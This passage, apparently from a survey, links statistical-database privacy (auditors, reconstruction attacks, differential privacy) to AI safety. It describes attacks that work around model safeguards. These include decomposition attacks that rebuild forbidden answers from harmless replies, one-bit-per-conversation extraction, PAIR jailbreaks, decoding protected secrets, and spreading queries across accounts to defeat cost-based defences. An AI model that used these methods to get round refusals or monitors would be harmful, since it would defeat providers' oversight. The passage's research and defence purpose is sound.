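The auditor for sums uses this definition. Before answering a question, it generates many imaginary databases that fit the earlier answers, drawing them from the shared distribution. It computes the answer from each one and checks whether giving that answer would push anyone's probabilities outside the limits. If too many of these answers would, the auditor denies the question. To the user, the real database is another draw from the same distribution, so the share of imaginary databases that cause a breach estimates the risk of answering. The auditor is simulatable because it decides without using the true answer.

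If each of *n* values lies between 0 and 1, every possible database is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. Each answered sum restricts the possibilities to a flat slice through the cube, so the databases that fit all the answers lie in the region where the slices meet. If all points were equally likely at the start, the points in that region are still equally likely. The auditor samples points there at random and counts how often a given person's value falls in a given range.

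Methods that do this with a small error take polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The auditor uses a slightly stricter λ to allow for the error. The guarantee also covers other log-concave distributions, a family that includes the bell curve. Real incomes usually tail off too slowly at the top to be log-concave, so the guarantee doesn't quite fit the salary examples common in this field. It also assumes that people's values are independent, which is doubtful for infections within a household.

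Polynomial time can still be very slow. Suppose δ is 1% and *T* is 100. Spreading the risk evenly allows a risk of one in 10,000 per question, and estimating a risk that small directly takes well over 10,000 imaginary databases. The auditor then needs further samples for each database to work out how the answer would change the user's beliefs. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter that this may be impractical for large databases. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* makes a similar criticism of existing auditors that protect ranges of values. In that paper, Lu and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to reduce the computation.

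### How many questions survive

An auditor that denied almost every question would be safe but useless, so its value depends on how many it can answer. Nabar and colleagues studied this for sums and found few denials in large databases. If users ask for totals over randomly chosen groups, the expected number of questions before the exact auditor's first denial is proportional to the number of records. It can't do much better, because it can never give as many independent answers as there are records. By contrast, if a database relies on limiting overlap so that no two groups share more than one person, and every group contains a tenth of the records, users can ask only about ten questions.

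Real users, however, select people by age, diagnosis or region rather than at random, and their questions cluster around the same topics. The result for random questions shows that auditing sums isn't necessarily hopeless, but it doesn't predict how often a hospital's researchers would be denied an answer. A survey chapter in a book edited by Aggarwal and Yu, written by four people who worked on the 2006 study, describes utility as poorly understood and suggests that some general questions, such as the number of HIV-positive people in a country, should always be answerable.

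A single hostile user could make an exact auditor withhold the national total of HIV-positive people. If the user first asks for that total excluding one named person, the auditor may answer, since the answer reveals nobody's status. But the full total would then reveal whether that person is HIV-positive, so the auditor must deny it to every user who shares the log. An operator could prevent this by entering the most important totals in the log before accepting any questions. The auditor would then deny the hostile question, but the operator would have to know in advance which totals matter most.

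### Why every user counts as one

The sabotage works because users share a log, but with separate logs, cooperating users could combine their answers to determine someone's exact value. The operator can't see who is cooperating, so it is safest to assume that everyone is. If all the answers together don't determine anyone's exact value, no smaller group of users can determine one by pooling their answers. Operators of AI services face the same uncertainty with accounts they can't link, which a later section covers.

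The argument about denials also holds under this assumption. An auditor for maxima may deny one user's question because of an answer it gave to someone else, and the user can learn something about that answer from the denial. This doesn't harm the people in the database, because the auditor has already checked that all its answers would be safe if a single person had them.

The system may deny an honest researcher an answer because of questions that strangers asked years ago, and the operator may have to keep a long history of questions for as long as the data remain sensitive.

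A strict definition of privacy, called "perfect privacy", removes the need for the shared log. It requires that answers not change the probability of anything about the protected information, even slightly. The survey chapter describes a proof that, if each possible record is in the database independently of the others, a set of questions can violate this condition only if one of them violates it alone. The auditor can then judge each question separately, and users gain nothing by cooperating. But if a company wants to protect its staff's phone numbers and keeps them in the same table as their names, the auditor would have to deny a request for the names alone, because the length of the list reveals something about how many phone numbers there are.

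## How many questions can be answered safely

The auditors described so far either give the exact answer or refuse. An operator could instead answer every question but make each answer slightly wrong, for example by reporting 52 cases of a disease when there are 49. Anyone who subtracts one such total from another gets mostly noise. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a lower limit on how much noise this protection requires. Their result led to differential privacy, which replaces the auditor's judgement of each question with a budget.

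### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

Dinur and Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as a 1 if the person has HIV and a 0 if not. An attacker who knows who is in the database names any group of them and asks how many have a 1. The database returns the true count plus an error of at most *E*.

Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible group. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives a short proof that the attacker can then recover all but 4*E* of the bits. The attacker goes through every possible list of *n* bits, discards any list whose count for some group differs from the database's answer by more than *E*, and accepts the first list that isn't discarded. There is always such a list, because the true one is never discarded.

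The accepted list contains at most 4*E* mistakes. Suppose it shows more than 2*E* ill people as healthy, and consider the group of exactly those people. Their true count is more than 2*E*, so the database's answer was more than *E*. The list's count for them is zero, so the attacker would have discarded it. By the same argument, the list shows at most 2*E* healthy people as ill. The questions cover every group, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one would expose a bad list.

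Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give an example in which an attacker recovers at least 80% of the bits from answers with a 5% error. If each bit records whether a person is ill, this is a serious breach when half the people are ill, but when only one in ten is ill, guessing that everyone is healthy would do better. The attack is also impractical because it requires a query about every possible group, and 100 patients form more than 10³⁰ groups.

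Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups and needs only a number of questions proportional to *n*. The attacker then uses linear programming, rather than testing every list, to find a value between 0 and 1 for each person so that the values fit all the answers to within *E*, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. The number of mistakes is at most a constant times *E*², so the attacker recovers nearly every bit if *E* is well below the square root of *n*.

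The square root arises because errors partly cancel. Suppose a list is wrong about *m* people. A random group contains about half of them, and some raise the list's count for the group while others lower it. The resulting error is still typically on the order of √*m*, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely gives equal numbers of heads and tails. Answers with much smaller errors than that will show that the list is wrong, so a wrong list can remain consistent with the answers only if *m* is no more than about *E*².

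Researchers would also like the noise to stay below √*n*. If the people in a database are a sample from a larger population, chance alone moves a count by an amount on the order of √*n*, or 100 for a sample of 10,000. Researchers already accept that uncertainty, so smaller errors would matter little to them. But the second attack works when the noise is below √*n*.

According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the attack can still run efficiently if a quarter of the answers are completely wrong. The groups need not be strictly random. Ordinary questions can be enough, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. But if users ask only how many people fall into each of several separate bands, or above a threshold, an operator can protect individuals with much less noise than √*n*.

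The theorem therefore rules out a database that accurately answers very many general questions and still protects the people in it. Statisticians have often asked Dwork for a single noisy table from which they could later calculate accurate answers to any question. The theorem rules this out too, because an attacker could use the table to answer all the questions in the attack.

Adding more noise than √*n* isn't necessarily safe, though. An operator could pick half the records at random and answer every question from those alone. No attacker could reconstruct 75% of the secret bits, because the answers don't depend on the other half. But the answers might still expose everyone in the chosen half.

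### Reconstructions of real data

Aircloak sold a query system called Diffix and promised that analysts could ask it an unlimited number of questions with very little error in the answers. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe their attack on Diffix, in which they tried to learn which of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had a particular status.

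Diffix added more noise to questions with more conditions, which should have made it hard to ask about random groups. Cohen and Nissim avoided the extra noise by selecting customers with a short arithmetic rule based on their identification numbers. With this rule, the noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4. They asked 3,500 questions about a set of 73 loans and recovered every loan's status correctly, then did the same for sets of 110, 130 and 142. The square roots of the set sizes run from about 8.5 to 12, so the noise was well within the range that is unsafe under the theorem.

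Far fewer questions would have produced nearly the same result. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, Cohen and Nissim recovered, on average, more than 95% of the bits from 1,150 questions and more than 99% from 2,050. The calculations took less than four seconds on a laptop.

*When the signal is in the noise* (2018) reports that Aircloak responded by restricting the functions analysts could use in a question. A different team broke the system again in a second contest in 2020. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* reports that Aircloak has since dealt with the weaknesses both contests exposed. However, such restrictions only remove particular ways of choosing groups, and the theorem applies to any set of questions that is random enough.

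Published tables can be enough to reconstruct individual records, even if nobody can ask further questions. The 2010 US census produced more than 150 billion statistics, some of them for blocks with a single resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild individual records of block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. They showed that in 70% of blocks, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every rebuilt record was correct. Those blocks held 97 million people, just under a third of the population.

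The rebuilt records had no names, and the Census Bureau had swapped some households between areas before it made the tables. To harm anyone, an attacker would have to match the records with another source. Abowd and colleagues estimated that in the fully rebuilt blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block.

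Critics dispute this second step more than the first. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that simple arithmetic on a few tables can rebuild the records of most blocks, but that the Bureau's matches to people involve randomness and the way it confirmed them involves a logical fallacy. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), which gives the Bureau's view, accepts that reconstruction alone is not a disclosure in the statistical sense. The Bureau nevertheless switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census.

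### Why no useful release can prevent every harm

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can guarantee this. In their example, a woman's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it reveals Gross's exact height, even if she isn't in it.

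The general argument has four premises:

1. The release is useful, so its readers reliably learn something that they could not have predicted.
2. The data contain a secret about someone, and a person with full access could find it.
3. The release does not reveal this secret to a reader who has no outside knowledge.
4. A reader may have any outside knowledge at all, including a hint that someone prepared from the data.

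The proof uses the unpredictable part of the release as a key to hide the secret in the hint. Suppose a hospital's annual report will contain a total whose last digit nobody can predict, and the secret is that a patient was admitted five times. The last digit turns out to be 7. The hint is that adding this digit to the number of admissions gives a number ending in 2. Before the report appears, the hint fits every possible digit equally well, so it reveals nothing. Afterwards, a reader can subtract 7 from 12 to get 5, the number of admissions.

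A longer secret needs a longer key, so the release must contain enough unpredictable information to supply one. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent the attack. If the noisy answers are close enough to the truth to be useful, the hint can include an error-correcting code that lets the reader recover the key. A reader with both the hint and the release then finds the secret almost every time, while a reader with only the hint almost never does.

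The fourth premise is the easiest to object to, because whoever prepares the hint must already know the data. Dwork and Naor describe the attacker as "arguably contrived". Their proof shows that an operator can't promise to prevent all such harms without making the release useless, but it doesn't show that the harms are common. The auditors that measured changes in belief avoided this problem by assuming that users knew only a shared starting distribution.

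Encryption comes close to what Dalenius wanted because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. In a statistical database, a key can't separate the two, because the attacker is one of the intended readers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy changes what the operator promises by comparing a release with what the database might have produced without one person's record, rather than comparing what readers know before and after the release. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a smoker called Alice. A study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, and someone who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. The conclusion might harm her, but the study would have led to it whether or not she took part.

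Let *D* and *D*′ be any two databases that differ by one person's record, and let *K* be a procedure that uses random noise to produce an answer. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers:

Pr[*K*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) is in *S*]

The condition applies in both directions, so adding or removing a person can't make any outcome much more or less likely. If ε is 0.01, no probability changes by more than about 1%. If ε is 1, a probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7. This holds whatever the reader already knows, including every other record in the database.

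For a count, an operator can achieve this by adding noise from the Laplace distribution. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. With ε at 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of about 141. That would hardly matter for a count of 50,000 people in a national database, but it would make most counts useless in a hospital with 300 patients.

This noise prevents differencing, because the two true counts differ by at most one case, which is tiny compared with the random error of 141 in each answer.

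### Adding up the loss

Someone who asked the same question 10,000 times could average the answers and reduce the error from 141 to 1.4. The operator must therefore set a leakage budget, which caps the total information that the answers reveal about any one person. Composition theorems give the rules for adding up the leakage from separate answers. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) begins with the simplest rule, which is to add the answers' ε values. If the budget is a total ε of 1 and each answer has an ε of 0.01, the operator can answer 100 questions.

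Simple addition assumes the worst case. The loss from a series of Laplace answers can reach the full sum only if the noise in every answer leans the same way, and Steinke notes that for *k* answers the probability of this is 2^−*k*. For 100 answers, that is less than one in 10³⁰. An operator who accepts a small probability δ that the loss will exceed the limit can therefore answer more questions. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula for this, known as advanced composition. For *k* answers that each cost ε, the total is:

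ε(total) = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

The first term is the main one and grows with the square root of the number of questions. With ε at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, 337 questions give a first term of 0.965 and a second of 0.034, which together just fit within the budget of 1. A slightly tighter formula from Steinke allows 349 questions.

Even these figures are conservative. In the examples in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition overstates the privacy loss by 30–40% compared with the best possible calculation. That calculation would allow more than 500 questions in this case, with the same noise and the same privacy guarantee.

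The operator can also fix the number of questions, *k*, and work out how much noise each answer needs. Under simple addition, the noise in each answer must grow in proportion to *k*. Under advanced composition, it grows in proportion to √*k*, and Steinke proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An operator who wants to answer about as many questions as there are people in the database, *n*, therefore needs noise on the order of √*n*, the threshold Dinur and Nissim found. With far fewer than *n* questions, the noise can stay below the sampling error. For example, in a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000, while each of the 337 answers has noise of about 141.

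### When the budget runs out

Once the answers have used up the budget, the operator has to stop answering new questions about the data. Waiting doesn't restore any of it, because users keep the answers they already have. The operator can still repeat earlier noisy answers, or publish anything calculated from them, without using more of the budget. The first users may use up the budget on trivial questions, so the operator has to decide in advance which statistics matter most and how accurate each should be.

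The operator could raise the cap instead, but this quickly weakens the guarantee. With a cap of 10, adding or removing one person could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

If the operator sets the cost of each question without looking at the data, the procedure is simulatable, so a denial at this point reveals nothing about the data.

Per-user budgets don't solve the problem of cooperating users. If one person controls fifty accounts, each with a budget of 1, that person's total could be 50 under simple addition. A single budget for everyone prevents this but, like an auditor's shared log, lets one user use it up for all the others. Privacy losses also add up across separate organisations that hold data about the same people, although Steinke points out that the organisations don't need to coordinate for their combined releases to remain differentially private.

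Budgets made case-by-case auditing less central because they avoid two of the problems Dwork raises with it, that the computation can be infeasible and that a refusal can itself reveal information. With a budget, the operator only needs to know how much each answer uses and keep a running total. The operator doesn't have to work out whether two differently worded questions mean the same thing, because each answer uses some of the budget.

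In exchange, users get noise in every answer, including those that would have been harmless without it, and eventually get no new answers. An operator whose users need exact totals, such as a company's payroll department, still needs an auditor or fixed groups.

### A leakage budget for a language model

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text, with a system that answers questions about a private document. A small model on the user's device can read the document, while a more capable model in the cloud receives only what the user agrees to share, such as the question. The two models write the answer together, and the cloud service receives the result. The system keeps a "leakage ledger" on the user's device.

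For each word or part of a word, the ledger compares two sets of probabilities. One comes from the cloud model's reply, which doesn't depend on the document, and the other also takes the document into account. The more the document changes the probabilities, the more the ledger deducts from the answer's budget, which is measured in nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). When the budget runs out, the device stops using the document and completes the answer from the cloud model's probabilities, so the user gets a less informed answer instead of a denial.

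Yuan and colleagues tested a cap of 16 nats per answer. On one set of questions that require facts from several passages, the cloud model scored 0.097 out of 1 when it saw only the question. Using the document raised the score to 0.158 without the cap and 0.157 with it, so the cap kept almost all of the benefit. But the small model scored 0.150 on its own, so the cloud model added little. On math problems with private numbers, the system solved 77% without the cap and only 1% with it, because a worked solution used 72 nats on average.

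The cap was also too loose to protect a short secret. A random six-digit code contains only 13.8 nats of information, so a 16-nat cap permits an answer that reveals the whole code. In a test with 48 questions that asked for such a code, the system never revealed it under the 16-nat cap, but the cap did not guarantee that result. A cap of 4 nats guarantees only that the cloud service's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%. Limiting that chance to one in a thousand would require a cap of about 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room to use the code in an answer.

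The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it limits only the average loss, not the loss in every case. It also requires a version of the answer that doesn't depend on the secret. The device can get one by withholding the document, but an operator has no equally simple way to get one when the protected information is in the model itself.

As in a statistical database, the losses from each answer add up, so Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one running total for each document. At 4 nats per answer, the maximum chance of guessing a six-digit code rises from 34% after one answer to 63% after two, and after four answers there is no guarantee.

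## What counts as leakage when the system answers in words

A leakage ledger like the one for private documents isn't practical when the protected information is in the model itself. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues instead measure leakage by how much more confident an attacker becomes in the answer to a forbidden question.

The idea grew out of an earlier argument in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) that checking one output at a time cannot protect a forbidden text, because a user can assemble it from permitted pieces. Even if a model is permitted only two replies, a user can have it spell out the text in binary, one bit per conversation, provided the model follows instructions well enough and no filter stops the requests themselves.

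A useful measure of leakage has to depend on what the user knew beforehand. If every part of a forbidden text counted as leakage, individual letters would count too. But as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, a user who knows how to put the letters in the right order already knows the text.

### Leakage as a gain in confidence

An inferential adversary is an attacker who tries to work out the answer to a forbidden question from answers the model is willing to give. Let p(before) be the probability that this attacker gives to the correct answer at the start, and p(after) the probability once the model has replied. The impermissible information leakage is:

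leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Suppose the forbidden question has four possible answers and the attacker has no idea which is right, so the probability they give the right answer, p(before), is 0.25. After a few innocent-looking replies, that probability, now p(after), is 0.9. It has grown by a factor of 3.6. The natural logarithm of 3.6 is 1.28, and multiplying that by 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.15 nats. The letters of the alphabet leave the probability unchanged, so their leakage is zero.

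Multiplying by p(after) gives little weight to increases that leave the probability tiny. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but after the second, the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The formula gives 1.98 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The measure also excludes confidence in wrong answers. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, would count an attacker becoming certain of a wrong answer as a large leak, because the attacker's beliefs have changed a great deal. Glukhov and colleagues leave this out because a provider has no reason to prevent it.

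### A cap on the total

A defence satisfies the (k, ε) leakage budget if an attacker who asks *k* questions can expect to gain at most ε information about the forbidden answer. This must hold for any *k* questions and for every set of starting beliefs on a list the provider draws up.

Nobody could check this directly. Even if users could ask only 1,000 different questions, there would be more than a quadrillion ways to choose six of them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a composition bound, similar to those for differential privacy, that starts from single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε on its own, then:

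total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*

*D* measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the protected fact is fixed. It is zero if, for example, the fact completely determines every answer. In that case the losses add up.

*D* can also account for the entire leak. Suppose the protected fact is a single digit. One reply contains a random digit, and another contains the last digit of the sum of that random digit and the secret. Each reply on its own reveals nothing about the secret, so ε is zero, but anyone with both can subtract one from the other to recover it. The bound still holds, but only because it includes *D*. A defence that judges each conversation separately can limit the *k*ε term but not *D*.

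### What the cap costs honest users

An early version of the paper includes a simple defence that meets the cap. Glukhov and colleagues adapted it from randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. For each request, the system returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. It sets *t* to the permitted leakage per answer divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible answer.

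Suppose the provider allows 0.5 nats over six questions and *D* is zero, so each answer may leak 0.083. If the answer to the most revealing question leaks 1.15 nats on average, *t* is 0.072, and the system withholds about 93% of its answers. A withheld answer reveals nothing, because the system decides at random without looking at the answer. This makes it like a denial from a simulatable auditor. But repeats must count toward the six questions. Otherwise an attacker could ask the same question until the system answered, which would take 14 attempts on average.

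Honest users lose just as much. If blanks are worthless to them, the service keeps only a fraction *t* of its value on every request where the system applies the defence.

A better-designed defence could do less damage, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for all defences that cap each answer at ε. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three amounts:

- the cap ε
- whatever the user would still not know after learning the forbidden answer
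- whatever makes an attacker more confident in permitted answers

A locksmith and a burglar may both want to know which of two locks is easier to pick. They need the same answer, so if the system limits what the burglar can learn, the locksmith can learn little more. Someone who asks when the locksmith's shop opens loses nothing, because knowing which lock is easier to pick would not tell them the opening hours. When many questions are forbidden, the forbidden question closest to a user's own sets the limit on what that user can learn.

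In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse questions about hazardous biology while keeping 93% of the original models' score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, those models were trained to withhold only the answers to the hazardous questions themselves. To stop people from assembling a hazardous answer from harmless ones, a model would also have to withhold the harmless answers, which many more users need.

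### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition attacks on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They chose 744 questions that at least one safety filter flagged as dangerous. A small model acting as the attacker could send up to six requests to a larger model behind several filters. The researchers compared the small model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the exchange. They did the same with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a request until it gets an answer.

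Decomposition leaked more than PAIR and set off the filters less often. In a smaller first run reported by Glukhov and colleagues, the better of two attacking models gained an average of 0.95 by decomposition and 0.43 by PAIR on 35 biology questions. On 64 chemistry questions, the same model gained 0.48 by decomposition and 0.32 by PAIR, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also attacked a model that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut the model's score from 66% to 38% on the hazardous test and from 82% to 76% on the general exam, but decomposition worked about as well as before. Presumably the model had kept much of the ordinary science from which the answers follow.

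Decomposition failed when the small model left necessary context out of its requests. It also failed on isolated facts, such as a threshold value, because the attacker had nothing to reason from and could only ask the forbidden question itself. A filter that judges single requests can still protect such facts.

All these models date from 2024, and WMDP's questions are only proxies, so the results show that the method works but not how much harm it could do today. Glukhov and colleagues draw this parallel with database privacy, which moved from removing obvious identifiers to limiting what combined answers reveal, and they hope AI safety will follow a similar course. How far it can do so depends on four assumptions that database operators could make.

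### Fixed secrets and open-ended knowledge

Nobody can list in advance every text that would help someone defraud pensioners, whereas a payroll auditor protects a known list of salaries.

The database methods apply best when a model holds a specific secret for someone. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number, told them never to reveal it and asked them for harmless things, such as a list of other numbers. All eight refused direct requests for the secret. The researchers then trained a small decoder model on replies to similar requests. In the most favourable set-ups, it recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable about four-digit secrets.

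Most models probably leak the protected number by avoiding it. If a model produces many lists of two-digit numbers and 47 hardly ever appears, 47 is probably the secret. The decoder couldn't recover unprotected numbers that Fairoze and colleagues placed next to the secret. Stronger instructions increased the leakage. With a one-line instruction to keep the number confidential, the decoder got 5% of Claude's digits right, no better than guessing. With a long, emphatic policy, it got 64%.

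This is the same mistake as an auditor's revealing denial, because the model's behaviour depends on the protected value. Fairoze and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to make the model produce the protected number exactly as often as any other. That is possible when the secret is one of 100 known values, but for secrets in ordinary prose they don't know which strings the model would have to treat alike.

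With a fixed secret, it is also possible to calculate how many questions an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use a standard result from information theory. If a secret has *K* equally likely values, each answer leaks *I* bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability δ of failure, the number of questions is at least:

((1 − δ) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

Recovering a six-digit code with a 1% chance of failure therefore takes at least 188 questions if each answer leaks 0.1 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, log₂(1/δ)/*I*, but it is unreliable for yes-or-no secrets. With the same chance of failure, it gives a minimum of seven questions even if the first answer reveals the secret completely.

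In experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Those who also saw the model's word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. This suggests that providers could slow attackers down by withholding word probabilities and reasoning.

Defenders of the comparison with databases can reply that a provider should write a list even for open-ended knowledge. WMDP is such a list, and leakage is well defined for each question on it, but the guarantee then covers only those questions. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking requests, uses judgement instead of a list. A response fails if it brings a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal". Like the leakage formula, this test compares before and after, but it applies to one response at a time, so every piece of a decomposed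 task could pass.

A provider could also try to make the model behave more like a database by allowing only short answers of a fixed type. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, a system that gives such answers, could still be misused. Repeated questions could reveal how many people in a group had a disease, and an attacker could refine a harmful plan by asking for one judgement after another.

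### Reasoning that the provider cannot trace

Row reduction works because everyone can draw the same conclusions from the same totals, whereas what readers conclude from a paragraph depends on their skill and what they already know. In the first run of the 2024 experiment, the first and second attacking models questioned the same larger model under the same rules, but the first gained 0.95 on the biology questions and the second gained 0.59.

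A provider can't solve this by testing its defences against the strongest attacker it can find, because the same replies may leak more to a less skilled one. Suppose the replies raise an expert's confidence from 0.9 to 1, a beginner's from 0.25 to 0.3, and a competent amateur's from 0.25 to 0.9. The leakage is 0.11 nats for the expert, 0.05 for the beginner and 1.15 for the amateur. The amateur is the worst case because the expert had little left to learn and the beginner could make little use of the replies.

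The composition bound has a related weakness, because its proof treats the attacker as a perfect reasoner. A perfect reasoner who knew the rules of chess would learn nothing from a chess engine, but real players learn a great deal from one. Much of a language model's help similarly consists of working out consequences of things the user already knows. The 2024 experiment captures such help because it measures the confidence of an actual attacking model. But that confidence need not follow the rules of probability that the proof relies on, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's gains will stay under the cap.

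Outside knowledge makes this harder still. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) calls it ubiquitous, and Dwork and Naor's impossibility proof depends on it. A user may already know every step of a dangerous procedure except one. A reply that would be trivial to anyone else then supplies the missing step, and the provider has no way to know.

Differential privacy offers the best reply, because its guarantee holds no matter what the person reading the output already knows. The equivalent for a model would be to compare its answers with those of a second model that never learnt the dangerous material. If the answers were nearly the same, the dangerous material would have had almost no influence on what the attacker saw, so the attacker's reasoning wouldn't matter.

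A developer could try this for a few documents by leaving them out of training. It is much harder for a whole subject, because the subject has no clear boundary and the result for the unlearned model suggests that much of what an attacker needs is in harmless, related material.

### Knowledge that is available elsewhere

A salary database is usually the only place where an outsider could learn someone's exact pay, whereas much of what a language model can explain is also in textbooks and on websites. The leakage formula accounts for what the attacker already knows, but not for what they could easily look up.

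This is fairly simple to fix in principle. The provider can let the test attacker use a search engine first and measure p(before) once the search is done. If searching alone raises the attacker's confidence from 0.25 to 0.7 and the model then raises it to 0.9, the model's contribution is 0.23 nats instead of 1.15. Differential privacy likewise counts only what a person's participation adds.

The corrected figure can be too low because it ignores effort. A model may add no new fact but replace a month of reading with an afternoon of questions. To measure this, a provider would have to choose a time limit and compare attackers who are all given that much time.

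The objection matters much less for the other kinds of probing, because someone who maps a refusal boundary or collects answers to copy a model is after information about the model itself. No library has a record of where a particular model starts to refuse or which tasks it can do. This information is also closer to a fixed secret, since each possible request has some probability of being refused.

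### A service that cannot stop answering

A public AI service can't stop answering when its leakage budget runs out, as a database can, and a budget shared by all its users would run out almost immediately. If the provider set the budget at 1 nat and counted each answer as 0.001 nats, a service that gives a million answers a day would use it up after 1,000 answers, in about a minute and a half.

The provider could instead stop answering requests on one subject at a time, much as the device in the private-document system stops using the document but continues to answer. That would preserve most of the service. But the provider would have to recognise which requests relate to the subject, and a decomposition attack consists of requests that seem unrelated to it. The refusal would also have to be permanent, and it would affect everyone who studies or works in the field.

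A separate budget for each account would avoid both problems if each attacker had only one account. The provider could also make further answers more expensive instead of cutting anyone off.

### Charging each account for its leakage

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tried this on image classifiers to deter people from copying them. A user's computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error before the user can read an answer. The puzzles get harder, and so take more computing time, as the account's estimated leakage grows.

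To estimate the leakage, the provider trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each image. The estimate is low if nearly all the teachers agree, because the answer then reveals little about any part of the training data, and higher if the vote is split. The provider adds up the estimates for each account and compares the total with that of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The required computing time rises exponentially with the difference.

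The table gives results for a classifier of handwritten digits. The last column is the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Images the user sends | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary use | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Synthetic images | 2,000,000 | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
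| Digits, efficient copying method | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles made copying with unrelated photographs about 290 times slower. But an attacker with genuine images of digits took only 14% longer and got the best copy. The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how unusual the queries are, and this attacker sent the same kind of images as ordinary users. Dziedzic and colleagues note that such images may be hard to collect, but ordinary questions for a language model are easy to find.

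The estimate also does not transfer directly to prose. The classifiers chose among ten labels, so the teachers' votes were easy to count. And the votes measure what an answer reveals about the training data, not what it adds to an attacker's knowledge of a forbidden subject.

The method also assumes that the provider can tell which queries come from the same user. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that fake accounts wouldn't help, because the attacker must solve puzzles on every account. But puzzle time grows exponentially with excess leakage, so an attacker gains by splitting queries across accounts. Suppose one account has accumulated enough excess leakage to make its puzzles take 256 times as long as normal. If the attacker had spread the same excess evenly over eight accounts, each account's puzzles would take only twice as long as normal, because 256 is 2 to the eighth power.

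As an alternative, they suggest pricing each query on its own, regardless of which account sends it, but they left this for future work. This would remove the need for linkage but share the weakness of a stateless monitor, because honest users would pay as much as an attacker for the same query.

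## Monitors that judge a request by the requests before it

Several research groups have built stateful monitors for decomposition attacks, and these differ mainly in how much history they use. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that spread a harmful aim over several turns, notes that a monitor commonly needs the whole conversation to detect an aim that builds up within it. If the attacker divides the pieces among separate sessions, the monitor also needs a way to link those sessions. A longer history can expose more attacks, but it takes more computation and mixes in requests from unrelated people.

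### Rereading one conversation

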